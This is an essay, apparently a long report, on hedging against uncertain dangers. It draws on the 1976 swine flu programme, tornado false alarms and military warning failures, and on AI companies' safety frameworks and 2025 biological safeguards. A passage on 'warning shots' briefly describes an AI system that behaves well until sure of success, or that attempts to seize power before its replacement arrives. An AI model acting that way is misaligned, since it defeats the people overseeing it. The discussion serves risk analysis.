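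On 10 March, experts advising the Center for Disease Control (CDC) met to discuss vaccines. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not share these numbers at the meeting. The decision whether to make more vaccine was urgent because manufacturers, who grew it in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished that year's production and usually slaughtered their roosters at that point. If they did so, they could not start again for several months. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everybody, but the experts did not settle the question at the meeting.

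CDC's director, David Sencer, then combined manufacture, planning and mass vaccination in one proposal, with a deadline of about two weeks. President Ford accepted it, and Congress provided $135 million. Disputes over manufacturers' liability and children's doses delayed vaccinations until 1 October. By mid-December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. In that time, only one person caught swine flu without a direct link to pigs.

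Meanwhile, CDC monitoring found an apparent link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination. Early estimates put vaccinated people's risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000, roughly 11 times the risk for others, and their risk of dying from it at 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million vaccinated people, that implies about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

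Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that the government should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to people. Only the decision to make it had a two-week deadline. Vaccination could have waited for a trigger, a level of evidence agreed in advance, such as a second outbreak of a given size. The Harvard Crimson had argued similarly in January 1977 that making enough vaccine for everyone may have been sensible, but giving it to healthy people before they needed it was not. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that producing the vaccine was a kind of insurance, and that the government had failed to separate producing it from deciding to use it.

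Sencer defended the programme three decades later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, written with Millar, a colleague who had helped to lead it. They write that officials feared the virus would spread faster than they could organise vaccination. They also argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that if the virus had spread, the benefits of vaccination would have far exceeded the risk of paralysis.

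The fear of delay had some basis. Immunity took two weeks to develop, while infection caused illness within days. In the second week of November, clinics and doctors vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that rate, reaching all 213 million Americans would have taken 33 weeks. A visible pandemic would surely have sped up vaccination, and some state officials who doubted the threat said they could have planned and finished it within two months. Even so, stored vaccine would have been a poor hedge without a tested plan for distributing it quickly.

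Separating the decisions would also have saved relatively little money, because $100 million of Sencer's original $134 million estimate was for the vaccine itself. The main benefit would have been avoiding paralysis, deaths and lost trust in CDC. Making the vaccine looks almost as burdensome as the full response if k counts only money, but much less so if k also counts these harms.

### What makes a good hedging action

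A good hedging action uses few resources, does a slow part of the response in advance, is easy to stop and is useful in several possible futures. It should use few resources because they are spent even if the danger never comes. Any estimate of those resources should include staff time and credibility as well as money. For example, CDC staff expected that a vaccination campaign would interrupt much of their work on other diseases.

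Early preparation should focus on the parts of a response that nobody can speed up later. In 1976, growing swine flu vaccine in eggs took months, however frightened people were. The law on manufacturers' liability looked just as slow until an unrelated outbreak, Legionnaires' disease, alarmed the country, and Congress then passed it in a week. It isn't always obvious which delays can't be shortened, but a trial run can help find them. Field trials that year showed that children would need two doses.

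Stopping is easy if the decision-maker can cancel, store or resell what the preparation has produced. Stockpiling a vaccine is easier to reverse than giving it, because officials cannot take a dose back from someone who has received it. A contract that allows cancellation after the first stage can therefore be a better hedge than a slightly cheaper one that does not.

It matters most that a preparation be useful in several futures when the warning is unclear about what form the danger will take, as many warnings about AI are. Swine flu vaccine gave little protection against other strains. Officials made this worse by combining it with the vaccine against Victoria flu, the strain already circulating, in the doses for people at high risk. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the government could protect such people only by releasing both vaccines together, despite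 the concerns about paralysis. The system for monitoring side effects, however, could be used in any later vaccination campaign.

Few preparations pass all these tests. Training emergency staff is useful in many futures but may shorten any particular response only a little, while a vaccine against one strain saves months only if that strain appears. The case for general preparations is therefore stronger when the warning is vaguer.

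### Do preparations stay limited?

Preparations can bring budgets, contracts and status to people who may then press for the full response. Neustadt and Fineberg found seven or eight personal agendas behind the swine flu programme. One adviser, Reuel Stallones, remembered it as a chance to "strike a blow for epidemiology". Influenza specialists also gained an ally in the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, who by early 1978 supported a permanent federal flu programme, although Congress had not yet approved it.

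But most of these agendas existed before the programme did, and they did not keep it going. When Sencer recommended suspending vaccination, officials did so within hours. The greater problem was that nobody had specified in advance what would justify stopping. The US General Accounting Office recommended that officials formally re-evaluate such programmes at fixed points. Neustadt and Fineberg also want officials to write down their assumptions at the start, along with the evidence that would make them change course, so that a review has something to compare the new facts with.

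Rivals may also read a preparation as a sign of hostile intent and become more dangerous. In the grid example, a preparation that costs 2 would have to raise the probability of an attack from 20% to about 31% before the government would do better not to prepare. A defensive measure such as safer control software is unlikely to raise it that much, and may even discourage an attacker. Preparations that would also help a government strike first, or a company win a race, are more likely to provoke a reaction.

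If a government prepares only after an early warning, rivals can infer that it now expects trouble. Routine preparation reveals much less because it would have happened anyway. This is a reason to prepare without waiting for a warning, even if k is somewhat above 4.1.

Preparations may also become an excuse for delay, since officials can point to them whenever someone asks them to do more. In 1976 some officials instead feared being blamed for only preparing. One warned Sencer that if people died in a pandemic, critics would say of the government's vaccine that "they put it in the refrigerator". Agreeing in advance on the evidence that would trigger a full response helps in both situations, because it gives officials a reason to hold back until that evidence arrives and makes it harder to hesitate afterwards.

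The case for limited preparation weakens quickly if the trigger for the full programme is unreliable. If there is a one-in-five chance that the late warning never comes, or that the government fails to act on it, the highest cost at which preparing after an early alarm is better than starting the full programme falls from 10.9 to 6.8. If the chance is one in two, it falls to 0.7, so the government should start the full programme after the early alarm unless preparation costs almost nothing.

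## False alarms and missed alarms

After an early warning, decision-makers can either start the full programme or only prepare and wait for a clearer warning. The better choice depends on how much harm a false alarm actually does and how often clear warnings fail.

### What a false alarm costs

So far, the only cost of a false alarm in the grid example has been the 20 units that the government spends on the three-year programme. With all the other numbers fixed, the early signal is worth

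V = 8.4 − 16f

where f is its false-alarm rate. At the original rate of 0.3, this gives 3.6. The early signal falls behind the late one, which is worth 1.5, once f passes about 0.43, and it is worth nothing at about 0.53.

A false alarm can also displace other work, because engineers replacing control software cannot fix something else. It can reduce trust too, so people respond less fully to the next alarm. In the formula, displaced work adds to the cost of the programme. Lost trust reduces the share of the loss the programme prevents, for example because grid operators who doubt the warning install the new software late or only in part. The table shows how far each number could move, with the others unchanged, before the early signal loses its advantage.

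| What changes | Original value | Early signal no better than the late one | Early signal worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Cost of the programme, including displaced work | 20 | 25.5 | 29.5 |
| Share of the loss prevented | 80% | 65% | 54% |

Smaller changes are enough if they occur together. For example, if the programme really costs 23 and prevents 72% of the loss, the early signal is worth only 1.3.

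Direct costs can be large even when each alarm requires little of people. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. Those warnings covered whole counties, including many people outside the storm's path. Vague warnings about AI have a similar problem, since they give everyone some reason to respond without indicating who is not at risk.

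Crowding out is harder to measure. The 1976 swine flu programme diverted resources from other health risks, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. In AI safety, crowding out could matter more than the money spent, because few people have the skills to investigate a suspected danger, and they cannot look for other dangers while they are investigating one.

### Do people stop listening?

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornadoes are a good case for studying whether false alarms reduce trust. Researchers usually measure false alarms by this share, called the false-alarm ratio. The ratio is 63% for the early signal in the grid example.

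Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that were false). Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%, an effect about as large as that of lead time. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties either by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

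Forecasters have since moved towards fewer false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that they have raised their threshold for warnings, so they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the paper that the change had merit.

Other researchers have found little or no loss of trust. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and compared their answers with local warning records. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. Respondents had little idea what the ratio was and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely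 also notice more false ones.

Neither study settles the matter. Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they had done. Their survey also covered little variation in false-alarm ratios, because the average in participants' counties was 87–88%, and about 30% of participants lived where every recorded warning had been false. Simmons and Sutter used actual deaths and injuries, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways that a statistical comparison misses.

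Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, describe further studies for and against the view that false alarms reduce compliance with warnings. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, participants decided whether to treat roads against ice, and reducing false alarms did not significantly increase compliance. In a survey of 640 undergraduates by Jauernic and van den Broeke, the odds of taking shelter fell by nearly 1% for every 1% increase in the share of warnings that students believed to be false.

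Even the larger estimates would not reverse the result in the grid example. After a correct early warning, the programme leaves 20 of the 100 units of loss. If lost trust increased that remainder by 12–29%, as with tornado deaths, the early signal would still be worth between 2.8 and 3.3 units. The comparison is rough, because sheltering from a tornado takes minutes and costs little. A finance ministry that has paid for one unnecessary three-year programme might be much less willing to pay for a second.

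Early warnings may also lose trust before anyone can know whether they are false. Longer lead times for tornado warnings reduce deaths only up to about 15 minutes. Black and Ashley (2011) mention that this may be because people decide a warning was false if no tornado appears soon after it. A warning made in 2026 about a danger in 2030 cannot be proved wrong by 2028, but much of the audience may have stopped listening by then.

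### How lost trust raises the threshold for warning

Sawada and colleagues built a model to see how forecasters should respond if false alarms do cost trust. In the model, a town's preparedness is the average of its memory of past floods and its trust in warnings, each roughly on a scale from 0 to 1. Memory rises after a damaging flood and fades by 2.8% in each year without one. Trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. If forecasters warn of a flood, the damage is

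damage with a warning = damage without a warning × 0.2^P

where P is preparedness. A fully prepared town suffers 20% of the damage that it would have suffered without a warning. Five false alarms in a row would lower trust by 0.5 and preparedness by 0.25, so the town would suffer 30%, even if its memory of floods had not faded at all.

In an older version of the model that leaves out trust, forecasters who lose nothing from false alarms should warn at almost any probability of flooding. When trust is included, they should wait for a fairly high probability even if responding to a warning is free, because each false alarm reduces trust and so makes the next flood worse. The choice of threshold matters most in a town with high flood defences, where floods are rare and forecasters get few chances to win back trust by being right.

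That finding is discouraging for AI, where the worst events may never have happened and a forecaster may have no past successes. But it follows from the rule for trust, which Sawada and colleagues admit the data do not fully support. If a missed flood reduces trust much more than a false alarm does, the best threshold is lower.

Forecasters who warn more than once have the added problem that they may need to retract an early warning. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, illustrate this with two years of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. At the standard time, one day ahead, forecasters warn if the probability of more than 50 mm of rain in a day exceeds 25%. They can also warn two days ahead. The penalty is 1 point for warning only at the standard time and 15 points for warning early and then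 retracting the warning.

Suppose q is the probability that tomorrow's forecast will still justify a warning. The average loss is 15 × (1 − q) from warning early and q from holding back, so warning early is better only if q is above 15/16, or about 94%. In the Australian data, forecasters could be that sure only when the probability of heavy rain had already reached 35% in one forecasting system and 40% in the other, well above the standard 25%.

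Taggart and colleagues chose the figure of 15 for illustration and did not measure it. Their score also leaves out how much damage people could prevent with an extra day, which is the main reason to warn early. It does describe the incentives of an agency that worries more about embarrassment than about protecting people too late. Such an agency will hold back early warnings that would have helped the people at risk.

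Stating a probability instead of a simple warning reduces the loss of trust from false alarms. Updating a forecast from 35% to 15% looks less like an error than cancelling a warning does. Taggart and colleagues cite LeClerc and Joslyn's finding that including a well-explained probability increased trust more than false alarms reduced it. The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts as probabilities, so its repeated changes of date damage its credibility less than if each date had been a firm prediction.

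### How common are unnecessary precautions?

Critics of precaution often argue that acting on weak evidence leads to many needless regulations. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner (2013) collected 88 alleged examples and checked the scientific evidence on each. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist.

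| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, US regulators' long reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because officials expected a crop disease to return in force. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid justified precautions.

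The count of four usefully corrects the critics' lists, but it doesn't show that 5% of precautions are mistaken. Most of the cases came from a few authors who argued that governments regulate too much and picked cases that looked like overreactions, so the list is weak evidence about regulation in general. The result also depends on the 32 undecided cases. Without them, there are four false alarms and 28 real risks, so one case in eight is a false alarm. If half of the undecided cases turned out to be harmless and the rest real, false alarms would make up 20 of 64 cases, or almost a third.

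The comparison with ignored warnings is even weaker, because the two sets of cases were chosen too differently to show which error is more common. The agency's first report on early warnings, published in 2001, included only ignored warnings. Its editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones.

The definition also excludes harm from alarms that no regulator acted on. The MMR vaccine scare doesn't count as a false alarm because health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, even though vaccination rates in the UK fell. A useful count for AI would have to include such cases, since companies and the public may respond long before governments do.

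Hansen and Tickner argue that more research could not have prevented any of the four false alarms. When US regulators required warning labels on saccharin in 1977, for example, they knew that it caused bladder cancer in rats, but nobody could have known then that the mechanism did not apply to humans. The damage was smaller where people had alternatives. Food producers who could not irradiate food could still improve hygiene. After the swine flu programme, by contrast, lawsuits cost the government about as much as the vaccinations had.

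### GPT-2 and the alarms that followed

The best-known alleged false alarm in AI is from February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version. OpenAI cited concerns about malicious use, but called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts it more strongly, saying OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release". Some researchers approved of the caution, while others saw a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months, and by November the full model was public without the feared consequences, as RubicOnline (2026) notes.

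OpenAI said in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That makes GPT-2 a false alarm in the ordinary sense, although Hansen and Tickner would list it among the alarms without regulation. The decision to withhold the model could still have been right, just as the grower can be right to protect the trees on a night when no frost comes. Withholding it delayed outsiders' access by about nine months, and OpenAI could publish it at any time but could not undo publication. By the cost-loss rule, even a small probability of serious misuse would have justified a precaution with such a small downside. Safeguards against biological misuse raise a similar question, because companies adopted them before anyone had tested in a laboratory trial how much AI helps novices.

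The greater harm may have been to trust. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, reports that Anthropic gave access to only about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure. Anthropic later released Mythos to paying customers with added safeguards. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, treats this as proof that the company had "played the media like a fiddle" and cites GPT-2 as an earlier example of the same routine.

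After a false alarm, a reader should give the next warning less weight. Suppose a reader considers two possibilities equally likely. Either AI companies' warnings are informative, with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, or they are publicity, which appears 60% of the time whether or not there is any danger. If the prior probability of danger is 0.2, a first warning raises it to about 0.27. If that warning proves false, the reader should lower the chance that the warnings are informative to one in three. The next warning would raise the probability of a new danger from 0.2 to 0.24.

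The false alarm has made the companies' word less credible, but this reader didn't trust it much before. A reader who had trusted the companies completely would lose more trust. Either reader should be more skeptical only of claims that people must take on trust. The Mythos announcement came with evidence that outsiders could check, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. GPT-2's record has no bearing on whether those flaws existed, since it was a different model from a different company.

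Marcus's point about motives is stronger, since a company that sells AI benefits when people think its models are extraordinarily powerful. But the later release doesn't show which explanation is right. A company might add safeguards and release a model because the alarm was never serious, or because the safeguards and several months of repairs had made release less dangerous.

### Will a clear warning come?

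People who would rather wait usually assume that a clear warning will come in time, that someone will recognise it and that the people in charge will act on it. Dario Amodei, for instance, has written that much stronger measures on AI may eventually be justified, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

Military planners have long made the same assumption. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a meeting where US officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. After more than 90 minutes, they were further from agreement than when they started.

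In 1973, Israel planned on having 48 hours of unambiguous warning, enough to call up its reserves and move them to the border. Its intelligence service expected Egypt to begin any war with air strikes, as Egyptian military doctrine required, so it watched the airfields. Analysts also believed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft and enough Scud missiles. But Egypt had decided to start by sending ground forces across the Suez Canal. It had held exercises near the canal every year, so Israel was used to seeing troops there, and two days before the attack it announced that it had released 20,000 reservists. Israeli leaders understood what was happening only on 5 October and called up some of the reserves the next morning, the day the war began.

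Israel therefore had evidence of an attack but was waiting for different evidence. A decision-maker who plans to act on a clear warning has to guess in advance what it will look like, and an opponent (or an AI system) that learns of that guess can avoid giving that warning.

At Pearl Harbor, the evidence was scattered among people who did not share it. On 27 November 1941, the US Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make an aggressive move in any direction. The Navy did not share this warning, or its knowledge that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, with the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, about an hour before the bombs fell, radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft. An officer assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to ignore them. Copple argues that the two commanders in Hawaii had enough information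 to act but waited to be certain.

Copple concludes that US forces should base their plans on ambiguous warning. But both case studies are famous failures, so they do not show how often clear warnings fail. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the signals that mattered. Copple's own counterexample is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. US and British intelligence predicted it three months ahead, then confirmed the prediction with increasingly specific evidence.

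Even that success did not lead to much early action. A former US intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, points out that governments imposed the most important sanctions and greatly increased military aid only after Russian forces had crossed the border. The former officer partly blames incentives. An official who acts on a warning that proves wrong faces visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a correct one is spread over many people. The dates of the sanctions support the complaint that governments acted late, though intelligence officers have some interest in blaming the people they warn.

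The 2011 famine in Somalia shows how harmful this delay can be. The US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network began warning of a food crisis in August 2010. In March 2011, it warned that famine was possible if the spring rains failed, and they did. Aid increased sharply only after the United Nations declared a famine in July. In a 2013 study for the UN and the network, Checchi and Robinson estimated that the crisis caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, more than half of them among children under five.

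Doubt about the forecasts was only part of the problem. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the area and restricted aid agencies, and donors feared breaking US counter-terrorism law. A more accurate forecast would not have removed these obstacles. The declaration that finally brought in the money could not have come early, because the definition of famine includes a high death rate. Waiting for such a declaration therefore means waiting until many people have died.

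Officials who ignore clear evidence may be even more likely to ignore vague evidence, so these failures do not automatically favour early warnings. In the grid example, the early signal is still worth more as long as the government is at least 42% as likely to act on it as on the late one. If the late signal left enough time for the full programme, the early signal would be worth more only if the government were about three times as likely to act on it as on the late one.

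### Fire alarms and warning shots

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect a moment when everyone agrees it is time to act. He began with a psychology experiment from the 1960s in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it, compared with only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In Yudkowsky's view, smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish because they all know that everyone has heard it.

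Yudkowsky saw no equivalent for AI. Even experts can be badly wrong about their own field shortly before a breakthrough. In 1901, for example, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. Two years later, the brothers built an aeroplane that flew. Yudkowsky also complained that people who said it was too early to worry rarely named the evidence that would change their minds.

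Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that the fire alarm comparison is misleading. People often ignore real fire alarms, and societies respond to many dangers that have no alarm. Concern can also become respectable gradually, as more people express it and better evidence appears. On this view, a public response is still worth pursuing without one decisive signal, and the lack of such a signal is a reason to make it easier for people to voice concern.

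Events since then support parts of both arguments. The National Cyber Security Centre told all organisations that AI had changed their risks without a disaster to prompt it, which fits Grace's account. But a government agency loses little by issuing advice. Yudkowsky's argument is harder to dismiss for expensive measures, such as halting a profitable line of research, because people have a strong motive to find the evidence inadequate.

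Much of the discussion in 2026 has been about "warning shots", visible failures of AI that stop short of catastrophe. Many early writers on AI risk expected none, because they thought an AI system capable of seizing power would behave well until it was sure of success. Some people in AI safety now think warning shots are more likely. Companies replace their models often, so a system might make a clumsy attempt to seize power before its successor arrives. Current systems are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, and might misjudge what they can do. These people want to decide in advance how to interpret such an incident and which policies to propose afterwards, because the first reaction could easily be wrong.

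Such planning has risks. People who expect an incident to help their cause may exaggerate weak evidence or, at worst, welcome harm. Some AI safety advocates also worry that each exaggerated claim makes the next claim less credible. The tornado studies suggest that this effect may be small among the public, but opponents of regulation have good reason to remember the claims that proved wrong.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht warns against relying on such incidents at all. Safeguards may stop amateurs but not well-resourced attackers, so the first visible harm may be very large. Near misses rarely make headlines, and jobs may disappear too gradually for any one month to seem alarming. People may also fail to connect an incident with AI. A cyberattack that AI made possible could look like the work of a skilled criminal group, and investigators might discover AI's role only after governments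 had finished responding.

Leicht also worries that a shock will lead to the wrong policy. After a scandal over faked videos, for example, a government might pass laws on video that do nothing about more dangerous uses of AI. Later incidents might then have less influence because politicians had already taken sides. Leicht compares this with the Maginot Line, France's fortifications against Germany, which German forces went around in 1940.

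Mythos drew worldwide attention before anyone had reported a disaster, which suggests that Leicht is too pessimistic about near misses. The concern about recognising AI's role is harder to answer. Leicht recommends investing in ways to identify quickly whether AI contributed to an attack or an outbreak. This would be a good hedging action, because investigators could use the same skills and records after many kinds of incident, including those in which AI played no part.

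## Safeguards at AI companies

Some AI companies have tried to name in advance the evidence that would make them act, which Yudkowsky had found missing. They do this in safety frameworks, written policies on what would make a model dangerous, how to test for that danger and what safeguards the model would then require. Safeguards take time to build, so a company that waits for a test to show danger may have a dangerous model and no protection. It therefore needs to start acting at a lower level of capability, called an alert level.

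### How far below the danger to set the alert

Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every d months. The company tests its best model every g months, and a safeguard takes b months from the alert to working protection, including the time to decide. In the worst case, the model scores just below the alert level on the day of a test. Nobody learns that it has passed that level until the next test, g months later, and the safeguard is ready b months after that. The capability has then grown by a factor of 2^((g + b)/d), so the safeguard will be ready in time only if

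alert level ≤ dangerous level × 2^(−(g + b)/d)

If a capability doubles every four months, tests run every two months and the safeguard takes eight months to put in place, the margin between the alert level and the dangerous level must cover ten months of growth. That is two and a half doublings, so the alert should be set at about 18% of the dangerous level.

An alert this early is ambiguous, because progress may slow before the danger arrives. Even continuous testing would raise the alert level only to 25%. A safeguard that was already built and only needed switching on would raise it to 71%, and the company could wait for much better evidence. Most of the margin in this example covers the time it takes to build the safeguard.

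The margin also depends on the speed of progress. If progress became twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the capability would double every two months and the alert would need to be set at 3%. A company that left it at 18% could finish its safeguard five months too late.

A company can also manage without a margin by holding back a finished model until the safeguard works. It loses revenue while it builds the safeguard, but customers cannot misuse the model because they don't have access to it yet. The delay does much less to protect against theft, or against an AI system that works against its own developer, because those dangers can begin before release.

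Companies struggle to measure the margin. Anthropic (2026) notes on its policy page that its original framework mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", which would put the alert at about a sixth of the dangerous scale. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer and could not predict one with confidence using its methods. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it also lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In the example above, the longer interval would lower the right alert level from 15% to 9%.

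### What the three companies' rules require

Google comes closest to the design in the formula. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could add to the risk of severe harm. Below them are "alert thresholds", which are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before Google next assesses it. These thresholds allow for growth between tests but not for the time needed to build safeguards, so in the example the alert would come at 71% instead of 18%. Google deals with build time mainly by delaying external release until the remaining risk is acceptable. It may wait until a model reaches the critical level to choose specific safeguards, which could lengthen the delay.

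The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has capability thresholds but relies more on regular written risk assessments than on a separate alert level.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert level | No separate level; judgement about how close a model is to a threshold | Alert thresholds below each critical level | High comes before Critical; OpenAI has also acted when it could not rule a level out |
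| Timing of assessments | Risk reports every 3–6 months; extra analysis for a significantly more capable public model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal one poses much greater risks | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and after substantial changes; more often if progress speeds up | Around launches, and in 2026 also on a model still to come |
| Response | Keep the 2025 biological safeguards or better; leaders weigh the remaining risks against the benefits | Assess how close the model is, then add safeguards, or raise the alert threshold if the danger is still distant | At High, no release until the risk is low enough; at Critical, safeguards during development too |

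According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it replaced that approach with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

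Anthropic's argument about competition may be right, but the change still makes its alerts less useful to outsiders. A government that expected an automatic pause might have prepared less. Now it has to allow for the chance that the company will respond to a clear internal warning by writing a report and releasing the model instead of pausing.

OpenAI issued a fast alert on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results, so outsiders heard of the danger nearly four months before AISI published its Zero Energy result. But a quick decision helps only if the company knows what to do next, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that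 OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

### The biological safeguards of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on a warning without knowing whether the danger was real. They feared that a model might significantly help novices, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make a biological weapon.

Anthropic published plans for stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, in October 2024. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 the following February, it judged the model to be far enough below the danger level not to need them. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model had improved on some weapons-related tests, so the company decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model whether or not that model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary and expected to need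 practice in running them. It activated them in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4.

The evidence about Opus 4 was mixed. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, which describes its testing and safety, that people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. The company considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures.

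But the ratio for Sonnet 3.7, released three months earlier, had been 1.53. At that pace, the ratio would have passed 2.8 within another three weeks. Two results from such small groups are weak evidence of a trend, but the ratio would have had to grow far more slowly to leave the seven months that Anthropic had between publishing its plans and the launch. The trial also could not have shown a fivefold improvement, since even perfect plans from participants would have scored only four times as high as the control group's.

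Other tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. But on one long virology task it scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that the company took as a sign of dangerous capability. Anthropic distinguishes between "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and harder "rule-in" tests, which can show that it is dangerous. Opus 4 had become too capable for Anthropic to rule out danger using the first kind of test, but the company had not established that the model was dangerous.

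That was enough under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which allowed ordinary safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, defended the same reasoning in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Such a rule triggers the alert when tests can no longer show that a model is far enough from the threshold, so the alert level depends partly on how good the tests are.

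OpenAI followed two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having reached High. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had announced that the company was adding safeguards, and Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, had reported that it expected its coming models to reach that level. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the model answered four of ten questions correctly on one hard biology test, while its predecessor, o3, averaged 1.5. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary treatment.

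Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company also searched past conversations for jailbreaks, which are successful attempts to get around the classifiers, and paid outsiders to report them. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The weights are large files, so the limit gives the company time to notice if someone is copying them. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's measures included training its model to refuse dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review.

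The main drawback for users was that the safeguards wrongly blocked some requests. Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of use and offered exemptions to vetted organisations. Biologists were probably affected most, especially those without an institution to vouch for them, because their legitimate questions most resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic described the extra computing cost as "moderate".

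Outsiders disagreed about the decisions. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the launch, complained that OpenAI had not said whether the security controls required at High were in place. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion from its test results, and whether such tests even measure the risk of amateurs developing weapons.

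### What happened in a real laboratory

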